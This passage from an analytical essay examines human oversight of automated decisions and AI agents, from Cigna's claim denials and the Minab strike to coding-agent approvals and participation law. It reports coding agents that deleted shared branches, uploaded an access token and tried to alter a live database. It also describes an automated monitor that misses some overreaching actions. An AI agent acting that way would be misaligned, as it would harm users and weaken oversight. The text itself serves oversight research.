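Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In court, it argued that the lawsuits that followed rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of the process, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these denials, and 1.2 seconds seems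 too short for a doctor to examine a claim.

Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many such cases they had cleared. A doctor who opened every file would have scored badly. Spatola warns that productivity targets and scarce time push people to accept a system's output routinely instead of scrutinising it, because they expect to lose more than they gain by questioning it.

Patients could appeal, but in one document Cigna estimated that only 5% would. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reported a claim from one of the lawsuits that about 80% of appealed denials were overturned. If both figures applied to the 300,000 denials, Cigna would have reversed about 12,000 and left 288,000 in place. We can't conclude that 80% of the remaining denials were wrong too, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed the denial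 of a $350 blood test. An outside reviewer found that the test had been justified, seven months after it was done.

Australia's benefits department reviewed about 20,000 files a year before Robodebt, under which it planned nearly 867,000 interventions. Checking these at 20 minutes each would have taken about 220 officers a year. Even at A$150,000 per officer, that would have cost A$33 million, a small fraction of the later compensation. The checks would have helped, however, only if the department had also dropped its income-averaging rule.

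### If review costs too much

Businesses object that broad review duties would cancel much of the savings from automation. Muney told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors, and that everyone benefits when insurers avoid paying for unnecessary care. In Colorado, Crenshaw complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of what its AI rules would cost businesses. This complaint is fair, because a small company might be able to use a tool that requires nine overseers but not one that requires 84.

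In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to its list. It expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. At $200 each, reviewing all the new denials this way would have cost about $3.6 million, and the plan would have lost money.

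Before it had the list, Cigna often paid small claims because reviewing them cost more than the bill, which was a sensible reason to limit review. An insurer that cannot afford to check a refusal can let the software approve claims by itself and pay the doubtful ones too, unless a doctor has time to look. The insurer then pays for the cases it doesn't review, and it can decide whether a doctor's time is worth the money.

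Limiting the use also costs money, because insurers that pay for unnecessary tests will pass some of the expense on in premiums. The argument for a limit is also weaker where the alternative to AI is no service. Patients at a clinic with no radiologist, for example, might reasonably prefer an unreviewed AI reading of their scans to none. The argument is strongest where the organisation saves money by skipping the check and somebody else bears the consequences of the mistakes.

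Crenshaw also asked Colorado to exclude tools that apply fixed "if-then" rules, arguing that they exercise no discretion. Excluding them would be a mistake, because Cigna's list was roughly this kind of tool, and the patients complained that no person exercised any discretion either.

### When a person cannot react in time

Speed sets a separate limit. A person can prevent a harm only if

waiting time + time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm

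Timing starts at the first sign of trouble that a person could detect. The table compares the Uber car and the warehouse robot from the earlier timing tests with two other cases. All times except the Uber warning are illustrative.

| Case | Time until harm | Time a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test car that warned its driver just before a crash | 0.2 seconds | A second or more |
| Faulty warehouse robot heading for a walkway | 12 seconds | 9 seconds on average, 13 in the slowest drills |
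| Bank transfer that a model approves | 10 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Benefit payment due next week | 7 days | 20 minutes |

Understanding the case is often the slowest part of review. A bank employee may see an alert within seconds and need only one click to stop a transfer, but she still has to work out whether the customer meant to send €4,000 abroad.

Whether a reviewer can act in time depends on how many cases are waiting as well as how long each one takes. Suppose the bank holds suspicious transfers for 30 minutes, and 12 arrive together for one employee who needs three minutes to review each. She finishes the tenth just as the hold ends, and the last two go through unreviewed. In a test with one transfer at a time, she would have had 27 minutes to spare.

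### Alternatives to real-time review

Gaube and colleagues say that researchers still need to work out what to do when effective oversight is infeasible. An organisation has several options, but most have drawbacks.

A bank can hold an unusual transfer for an hour to give an employee time to call the customer, though the delay may make an honest customer miss a deadline. Delaying an action works badly when waiting is dangerous, as with emergency braking.

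The bank can also limit which transfers the model may approve alone, for example to those of up to €500. If the model approves 1,000 of these a day and 2% are wrong, customers can lose at most €10,000 before staff review the day's transfers in the evening. The bank can decide in advance whether it is willing to refund that much.

An automatic cut-off can act faster than any employee. A bank's software, for example, might halt all transfers if 50 customers pay the same new account within a minute. But a cut-off catches only patterns that someone foresaw, and this one might also stop payments to a popular charity appeal. The bank still needs a person with the authority to restart the system and enough information to decide when.

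Review afterwards suits mistakes the bank can reverse. Like other systemic oversight, it protects later customers, but it doesn't help someone whose money has already reached a fraudster unless the bank refunds it.

If none of these measures keeps the possible loss acceptable, the organisation should not deploy the system for that use. Having an employee watch a dangerous system is not a good reason to approve it if she could not stop it in time.

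### Military targeting

In war, mistakes are irreversible and commanders have strong reasons to hurry. The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they had help from the Maven Smart System. Maven, software from the American company Palantir, combines satellite, drone and other intelligence data and identifies potential targets.

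A thousand strikes in 24 hours average one every 86 seconds, but this does not measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target. If 20 teams worked in parallel, each could have spent almost 29 minutes on a target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small", but he gave no figure.

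One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports 156 civilians killed, including 120 children, while a UN mission counted 157 dead and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility by September, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), though US officials had confirmed American involvement to reporters. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

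Most of what is known about the cause of the Minab school strike comes from officials who described the unpublished inquiry to Bloomberg. According to their account, summarised in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. For years, satellite images had shown a playground and walls separating the school from the base. Some analysts had noticed the changes, but the main targeting database did not include them. The officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. *Minab School Strike* (Shrivastav, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's investigation also found drastic cuts to civilian-protection teams.

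The role of AI is in dispute. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, denied that AI picks targets and described targeting as a process (Stan, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, 2026). Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

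These accounts are compatible. Software can work as designed and still recommend a school as a target if the database lists it as a base. An officer who checks the recommendation against the same database will find that the two match. More time would have helped only if the officer had used it to look at recent images or ask the analysts who had noticed the playground.

The evidence so far has not shown that AI makes strikes more precise. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or improved accuracy. The rise in deaths after Maven's introduction does not prove that Maven caused it, since the number and kind of strikes may have changed too. Crews under pressure have also made deadly mistakes without AI. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

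US policy does not specify how much review is required. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no minimum time. It also concerns weapons, so it fits software that recommends targets to staff poorly. The July 2026 commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* criticised the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. The Yeshiva World reported that US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, had tightened its targeting procedures after Minab and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. AI checks could flag an old record quickly, but they need newer images or reports to compare it with.

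Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results of strikes, because a military that does not check them cannot learn whether its tools help. He is right that such checks could prevent another strike like the one in Minab, but that strike should itself have been delayed for review. Attackers largely control how long they can spend reviewing a building that a database has listed as a base for years, because it will usually still be there the next day. By contrast, a crew that believes an aircraft is about to attack may have only minutes to decide.

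There is also enough staff time for review. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. If those 50 people worked 40-hour weeks, the old method took 4,000 hours. Spending half an hour on recent images of each target would take 500 hours, or one day's work for 84 analysts, which would still leave most of the time saved. Commanders might reply that waiting gives up surprise, which matters for targets that can move, such as missile launchers and leaders. That is a reason to review those targets first and fixed sites later.

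## Can people oversee AI agents?

An AI agent carries out many steps by itself, so the person overseeing it has to supervise those steps as well as judge the result. Most of the evidence on how people do this comes from programming. Software work accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through Anthropic's developer platform, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic is the American company that makes the AI model Claude and Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software.

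Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a typical mistake, adapted from the company's internal log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a project's code). The agent looked up the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those whose names matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

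### What changes over hundreds of steps

Small error rates compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and 300 steps only 5% of the time. Agents can do better than this by noticing and fixing their mistakes, for instance when a test fails, but they can also do worse because a wrong assumption early on affects everything that follows.

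The overseer usually sees only part of the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Someone who reads only the agent's closing summary may miss any error the summary leaves out.

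Agents also act before anyone has read their answer. A deleted branch may be gone by the time the user sees the summary, whereas a wrong diagnosis on a screen does no harm until somebody follows it. Other entries in Anthropic's log describe an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and another that tried to alter a live database.

People are giving agents longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of OpenAI's agent Codex. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at the same time at some point each week.

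### Five points at which a person can intervene

Suppose a developer asks an agent to remove expired discount codes from an online shop. She can control its work in five ways:

- Setting permissions in advance: she lets the agent edit files in one folder and blocks it from the customer database. The block holds even when she is not watching. But it covers only harms she foresaw, and the agent could still break the price calculation inside the permitted folder.
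- Approving a plan: the agent lists its intended steps, and she sees that it would delete past orders that used the codes. She can correct this misunderstanding before any work begins. She will miss problems that appear only during the work, and any departure from the plan.
- Approving each action: the agent stops before every command until she allows it. This can prevent a single destructive command, but only if she is still paying attention at the fiftieth request. It is also a poor way to spot harm that builds up over several innocent-looking steps.
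- Interrupting: she watches the agent work and stops it when it goes off course or repeats itself. She cannot stop a command that finishes before she has read it, or anything that happens while she is at lunch.
- Checking the finished result: she reads the changed code and tries out the shop. This is her best chance of finding faults in the product, but it comes too late if the agent has already emailed 5,000 customers.

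The first arrangement determines how much work the others involve. OpenAI lets Codex users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. The company's guide *Auto-review* recommends changing the boundary first if too many routine actions need review. That is good advice, because reviewing harmless requests leaves people less attention for dangerous ones.

### Do people read what they approve?

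Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They seem to think harder about a plan than about a single command, and a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

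One experiment gives more direct evidence of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving too many requests. Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a programming study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

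Anthropic was promoting a product that replaces these requests, and the testers had less to lose than real developers because they were not working on their own projects. People would probably do better than 13.6% on code they cared about. But the stakes were equally low throughout, so they alone cannot explain the decline. Part of the decline might come from differences between testers, if those who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest.

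A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. In an earlier Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interpreted this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

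That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of oversight. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone. On Anthropic's developer platform, the share of agents' actions with some form of human oversight also fell from 87% on simple tasks to 67% on complex ones. Claude Code made up for some of this by pausing to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it.

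### How experienced developers supervise agents

Usage data can't show what people are trying to achieve when they approve an agent's actions or interrupt the agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, each lasting about an hour, in July and August 2025. All used software agents at work at least weekly, and 12 did so daily. Thirteen had programmed for seven years or more. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

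The developers supervised agents in four ways: they set limits and standing instructions beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it run, and instead cut large tasks into small pieces that they could test separately, so each run was short and a mistake affected only a few files. One developer reported having to stop an agent, rewrite the instructions and start again, because redirecting it partway through didn't work.

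The developers discussed review most. They found an agent's code slower to read than their own, and whenever the agent fixed one problem, they had to check everything again in case it had changed something else. One developer read and approved every line of serious software, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes, which is reasonable if nobody will depend on the prototype.

Developers used four shortcuts to save time when reviewing an agent's work. Some judged the work by the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Many skimmed the code, the agent's reasoning or its summary for anything odd. Developers who did not know the subject tended to trust the agent. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding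 that the code "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems right for relying on the tests, if a person has checked that they cover what the software must do. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is much harder to defend, because that is where the reviewer is least able to notice a mistake. Anthropic's session data also suggest that knowledge of the subject matters. Sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge.

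The interviews record what developers said they did, and nobody measured how many errors they caught. The developers also gave agents fairly small tasks, which made it safer to leave the agents unwatched. These habits may work less well for the day-long tasks that Codex users have since begun to delegate.

### Reviewing 45 times as much code

Anthropic's own engineering shows how much the volume of code can grow. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned stock market listing, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The Decoder had reported eight times the 2024 level for the second quarter. Output may have jumped that much in one quarter, or the two figures may measure different things.

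Suppose an engineer spent 45 minutes a day in 2024 reviewing a colleague's code. Reviewing 45 times as much code with the same care would take her nearly 34 hours a day. If she spent an eight-hour workday on nothing else, she would get through less than a quarter of it.

The volume of code overstates the problem somewhat. Agents may write longer code than people do, and some of it may be tests or one-off scripts. But even if only a tenth of the code needed careful reading, that reading would take the engineer more than three hours a day.

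At this scale, human reviewers can't read every line. An engineer can still decide what the software should do, check that the tests would reveal a failure, and read the parts where a mistake would do serious harm, such as payments or logins. For the rest she needs automatic checks, and someone has to find out how good those checks are. At OpenAI, an AI reviewer examines every proposed change to the company's code.

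### Letting an AI check first

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a similar arrangement in which a second AI model checks an agent's risky actions before they run, and a person handles only the cases the two models cannot settle.

In Claude Code's "auto mode", harmless actions such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without a check. A separate model checks the remaining actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A fast filter blocks anything doubtful, and a slower check then reconsiders what the filter blocked. If the action is still blocked, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the user takes over the approvals.

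*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's version with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within limits set in advance and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person. The second model approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found an acceptable alternative for four of those, so a person had to deal with only three.

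In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), far more than the testers did. It let 116 through, and the testers had refused only six of those. If the same testers had reviewed the commands it let through, the total blocked would have risen only from 937 to 943. People who saw three requests a day instead of 50 might look at them more carefully, but the experiment did not test that.

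The check did somewhat worse on real mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Users could often have settled this in a few seconds, but asking them every time would bring back many of the interruptions.

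As with reviewing only the riskiest outputs, people never see the harmful actions that the check lets through. Suppose 720 requests include ten harmful ones and the check catches 90%, about the rate that Trębacz and colleagues measured on artificial examples of agents exceeding their instructions. It refuses nine and approves one. A person who also reviewed a random 100 of the 711 approved requests would have only a 14% chance of seeing the harmful one. Over several months, though, such samples would show how often the check fails. They should also include actions inside the permitted limits, which OpenAI's second model does not examine.

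Data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

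An AI check is probably better than a tired person who clicks "approve" all afternoon. Anthropic doesn't present it as a replacement for careful review when the stakes are high, and still recommends that people examine such changes to live systems themselves. The time a company saves on routine approvals should go to those cases, especially where nobody can undo the action.

### Overseers who cannot see what their work achieves

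If people no longer approve each action, more of their work will be reading records afterwards. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied eight university tutors who did this for three months. The tutors reviewed an AI learning assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. The assistant was a chatbot, not an agent, but the researchers expect this kind of delayed review to become common for agents, because nobody could have followed all 2,493 interactions live.

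The researchers attended 12 weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. The tutors found the workload manageable but called the task boring and "like a chore". One said the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They could not tell whether their comments changed anything, and they missed contact with the students.

In the ninth week the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, receive feedback on their own comments and send messages to students. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' earlier comments. Tutors most liked the filter, which let them choose what to read, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. In the questionnaires, all but one felt more competent at the task than before, but the tutors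 still doubted that their comments mattered.

A better screen could not solve that problem, since the assistant's behaviour had changed only once in response to the tutors' work. It also could not show them what a good answer was. One tutor noticed having treated something as a fault in one chat and its opposite as a fault in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that someone in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave and take responsibility for that decision. Otherwise, whichever tutor reads the conversation makes that choice.

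The study had eight participants and covered only about three weeks on the new interface, so it can't show how common these problems are. It also did not measure whether happier tutors caught more errors. Still, an organisation can easily tell its reviewers each month what changed because of their comments, and it would probably learn something from finding that nothing had changed.

### Testing the human checkpoint in drug development

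Drug companies must be able to show regulators that their computer systems work as intended. In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this for AI agents, based on 113 documents and interviews with 18 experts. Many of the researchers work for companies with an interest in such agents, including the drug maker AstraZeneca and the chip maker NVIDIA.

Under their proposal, a company first rates the risk as if nobody were reviewing the agent's work:

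R = A × M(reversibility) × M(transparency) × M(patient)

A runs from 1, for an agent that only retrieves information, to 10, for one that changes its own rules over time. The multipliers for reversibility and transparency range from 1 to 1.5, and the one for effects on patients ranges from 1 to 3. For example, an agent that plans and carries out a study of how common a disease is has an A of 8. Its results are easy to withdraw and its steps easy to trace, but the results could indirectly affect patients, so R = 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10. That counts as high risk, even though people approve the research question, the choice of patient data, the analysis plan and the final report.

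The company then has to test those human checkpoints as part of the system. Burugupalli and colleagues consider a checkpoint effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent or contain the harm. Its position in the process matters too. Suppose an agent ranks hospitals for a drug trial, and one step fails to pass on how many patients each hospital can currently take. The final list may look sensible, and a reviewer who sees only the list cannot notice the omission. Neither could a reviewer who approved the plan before the omission happened. A tester could deliberately remove the capacity data and see whether anyone objects.

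The proposal makes it harder for a company to call an agent safe just because somebody signs off its work. But the researchers only applied it to four examples on paper and did not test whether reviewers then caught more errors. They describe the multipliers as illustrative, and the one for reversibility looks too small. If two agents are fully transparent and don't affect patients, one whose approved actions are hard to undo scores 7 × 1.5 = 10.5, about the same as one that rewrites its own rules but whose mistakes are easy to reverse (10 × 1 = 10). The proposal sets a minimum risk class for agents that affect patients' eligibility or care, whatever their score, and agents whose actions nobody can undo deserve a similar minimum.

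## How can affected people be given a say?

Suppose a city's housing office uses a model to rank the 5,000 households on its waiting list for social housing, and officers check the ranking before they offer anyone a flat. An officer can correct a household's recorded income, but she can't change how much the model counts children, disability or years of waiting. Any arrangement that gives the households a say in such matters can be described by who takes part, at what stage, on which decisions and with what power.

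A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the others. The office could consult tenants' groups about everything before it buys the model, yet still make every decision itself. Or it could let a panel of applicants decide only the layout of the rejection letter.

### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser in the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, concentrated on power. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she sorted the participation she had seen in American urban programmes into eight rungs, from the least power to the most:

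| Rungs | Arnstein's category | What this could mean for the housing model |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Non-participation | The office puts applicants on a powerless committee so that it can claim their support, or treats their distrust as a problem to cure |
| Informing, consultation, placation | Tokenism | The office explains the model, surveys applicants about it, or gives two of them seats on a board of twelve |
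| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Citizen power | Applicants negotiate the rules with the office, hold a majority or a veto, or run the allocation themselves |

Arnstein saw some value in informing and consulting people, but she objected that people who only get a hearing have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. She also admitted that her eight-rung ladder is a simplification, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless is a uniform group.

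The ladder makes it hard to pass off a survey as shared control, but it deals with only one of the four questions. A higher rung is also not always better, since many people waiting for a flat would rather have a fair system than attend evening meetings about how to run one.

### Four modes of participation in AI

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) adapts such distinctions to AI. It draws on nine traditions, including workplace design and theories of democratic deliberation, and asks why participation is needed, what is open to participants' input, who is involved and what form participation takes. The first question matters because an organisation may want a better product or more legitimacy, while others think affected people should be included simply because it is right.

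They replace the eight rungs with four modes. If the housing office consults applicants, they might rank several sets of rules the office has written. If the office includes them, they discuss those sets with one another and with experts. If it collaborates with them, they help write new sets, from which the office chooses. If applicants own the process, they decide how it runs and its outcome.

Delgado and colleagues applied this scheme to 80 research papers on participatory AI design and interviewed 12 of the researchers. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model itself, for example its input data or decision thresholds. None let them reject AI altogether, partly because of how the sample was chosen, since a project whose participants rejected AI at the start would probably not appear as a paper on AI design. Still, participants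 usually joined after the most important decision, whether to use AI at all, had been made.

The interviewees blamed short deadlines, small budgets and priorities set by management. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours, but that this was still better than nothing. That is true if the team learns of a fault and fixes it, but less clear if the organisation changes nothing and later cites the meeting as proof of the community's support.

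### Interviews and design workshops

Interviews are the easiest form to organise. The housing office could recruit 20 applicants, show them invented households, ask which they would house first and why, and compare their reasons with the model's ranking. In a design workshop, applicants and developers would work on the rules together, perhaps by acting out a refusal or sketching a better notice. Either method might take a small team a few weeks.

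The weak point is that the team picks the participants, asks the questions and decides what the answers mean. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues examined, and one interviewee described the method as "just talk to some of your friends". Only 18 projects involved the same people more than once. In one of these, on social robots, the team interviewed people, developed ideas with them and took the final designs back to their community. This last step takes little effort and lets participants object if the team has misunderstood them.

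### Consultation within an impact assessment

In an impact assessment, an organisation writes down before launch whom a system could harm, how, and what it will do about it. To consult people as part of this, the housing office would publish a draft in plain language, invite comments for a few weeks and explain what it changed. The main drawbacks are staff time and delay. A consultation can easily become a formality if the office has already signed the contract for the model.

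Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to carry out an assessment when its use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Under paragraph 9, the organisation must seek the views of the people whose data it uses, or of their representatives, but only "where appropriate" and without prejudice to commercial interests, public interests or security. These conditions give organisations a lot of room to avoid consulting anyone. European data protection authorities narrowed that room somewhat in 2017 guidelines, which advise organisations to record their reasons if they do not ask, or if they decide against the views they hear.

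The EU AI Act's *Article 27* adds an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use high-risk AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The housing office would have to do one, but an ordinary private employer with a hiring model would not. The assessment has to cover:

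- how, for how long and how often the organisation will use the system;
- which groups it is likely to affect, and the specific risks to them;
- the human oversight measures;
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The office must therefore name the groups at risk, but it does not have to consult them. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page adds only that, where appropriate, deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. The gap goes back to a political dispute. According to Gill-Pedro, a law scholar at Lund University, the Commission's original proposal did not include a fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Parliament added it, and member states contested it. Critics have faulted the final version for not requiring meaningful engagement.

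ENNHRI (2025), the network of European human rights institutions, calls stakeholder engagement essential to these assessments and asked the Commission to consult on the questionnaire that deployers will fill in. The questionnaire could narrow the gap without a new law if it asked deployers whom they consulted and what they changed as a result. Deployers must send the completed form to the supervisory authority, which would at least see when a deployer had no answer. The Act also lets a deployer reuse parts of its data protection assessment, including any views it gathered for that purpose.

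### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has its own treaty on AI. Article 16 calls for risk assessments that consider, where appropriate, the perspectives of stakeholders, especially people whose rights an AI system may affect. Article 19 calls for public discussion of important questions about AI. The Council has also published a voluntary assessment method called HUDERIA. Its four parts are an analysis of the system's context, an assessment of risks and impacts, a plan to reduce them, and engagement with stakeholders. For the engagement, users work out whom the system could affect, then decide what they want the engagement to achieve and which form suits that aim.

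The treaty is not yet in force. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Council of Europe lists 21 signatories, including all the G7 countries, but no other ratifications. According to the Council of Europe, the treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three by its member states, and takes effect at least three months after meeting that requirement. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three.

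Even then, the treaty may change little for companies in the EU. Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, includes a declaration by the EU that it will use the AI Act to apply the treaty's principles to private companies. As Article 27 shows, the AI Act does not require anyone to consult affected people.

### Worker representation

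Workers, unlike housing applicants, often have an organisation that already speaks for them. A union can collect complaints from hundreds of people and look for a pattern. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 ruling on the delivery company Deliveroo. A court in Bologna found that the company's system had unlawfully reduced couriers' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. A courier who got fewer shifts could hardly have worked out why from her own app.

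The AI Act gives workers only a right to information. Under Article 26, an employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them at work. This duty, like the one in Article 27, does not apply before December 2027. It corresponds to "informing", the third rung of Arnstein's ladder.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, goes much further for people who work through apps. Suppose a delivery platform employs 600 couriers in one country and wants a new system to assign their orders. The directive takes it through these steps:

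1. The platform seeks the views of the couriers and their representatives for its data protection assessment. The GDPR's "where appropriate" does not appear here. It then gives the representatives the assessment.
2. Before it uses the system, it tells the representatives in detail which data and main parameters the system uses and how much each parameter matters.
3. It consults them on the decision to introduce the system. They can bring an expert of their choice, and because the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it pays the expert's proportionate costs.
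4. At least every two years, it evaluates how the system's individual decisions affect couriers, "with the involvement of workers' representatives", and sends them the findings.
5. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of couriers' rights, the platform must take the steps necessary to prevent such decisions in future. These can include changing the system or abandoning it.

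The paid expert may be the most useful part, because a list of parameters is of little use to a representative who cannot interpret it. The directive also combines participation with rules on oversight. It requires enough staff to oversee the system and protects them from dismissal or other punishment for doing that job, including for overriding the system's decisions.

But the representatives have no veto. The directive also does not define "involvement", so a platform might send them a finished report and ask for comments. National laws should therefore specify that representatives help choose the questions and see the data. Couriers without representatives get only a written notice of the planned change.

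Self-employed couriers also have weaker rights. Where national law recognises their representatives, the representatives receive the data protection assessment, the information about the system and the findings of the evaluation, but the directive gives them no right to take part in the evaluation or the consultation. A platform that keeps its couriers self-employed can therefore leave them out of both. The directive partly counters this by presuming that couriers are employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls them.

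Most couriers cannot use these rights yet. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of it. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that the chamber representing Germany's states had asked the federal government for a bill in September.

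In the other 23 countries, couriers generally cannot enforce the directive against a private platform until their country writes it into national law. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late, and it fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a directive on whistle-blowers. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions also fear some countries will weaken existing labour law when they implement the directive. The directive forbids governments to use it as a reason for reducing protection.

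### Citizens' juries

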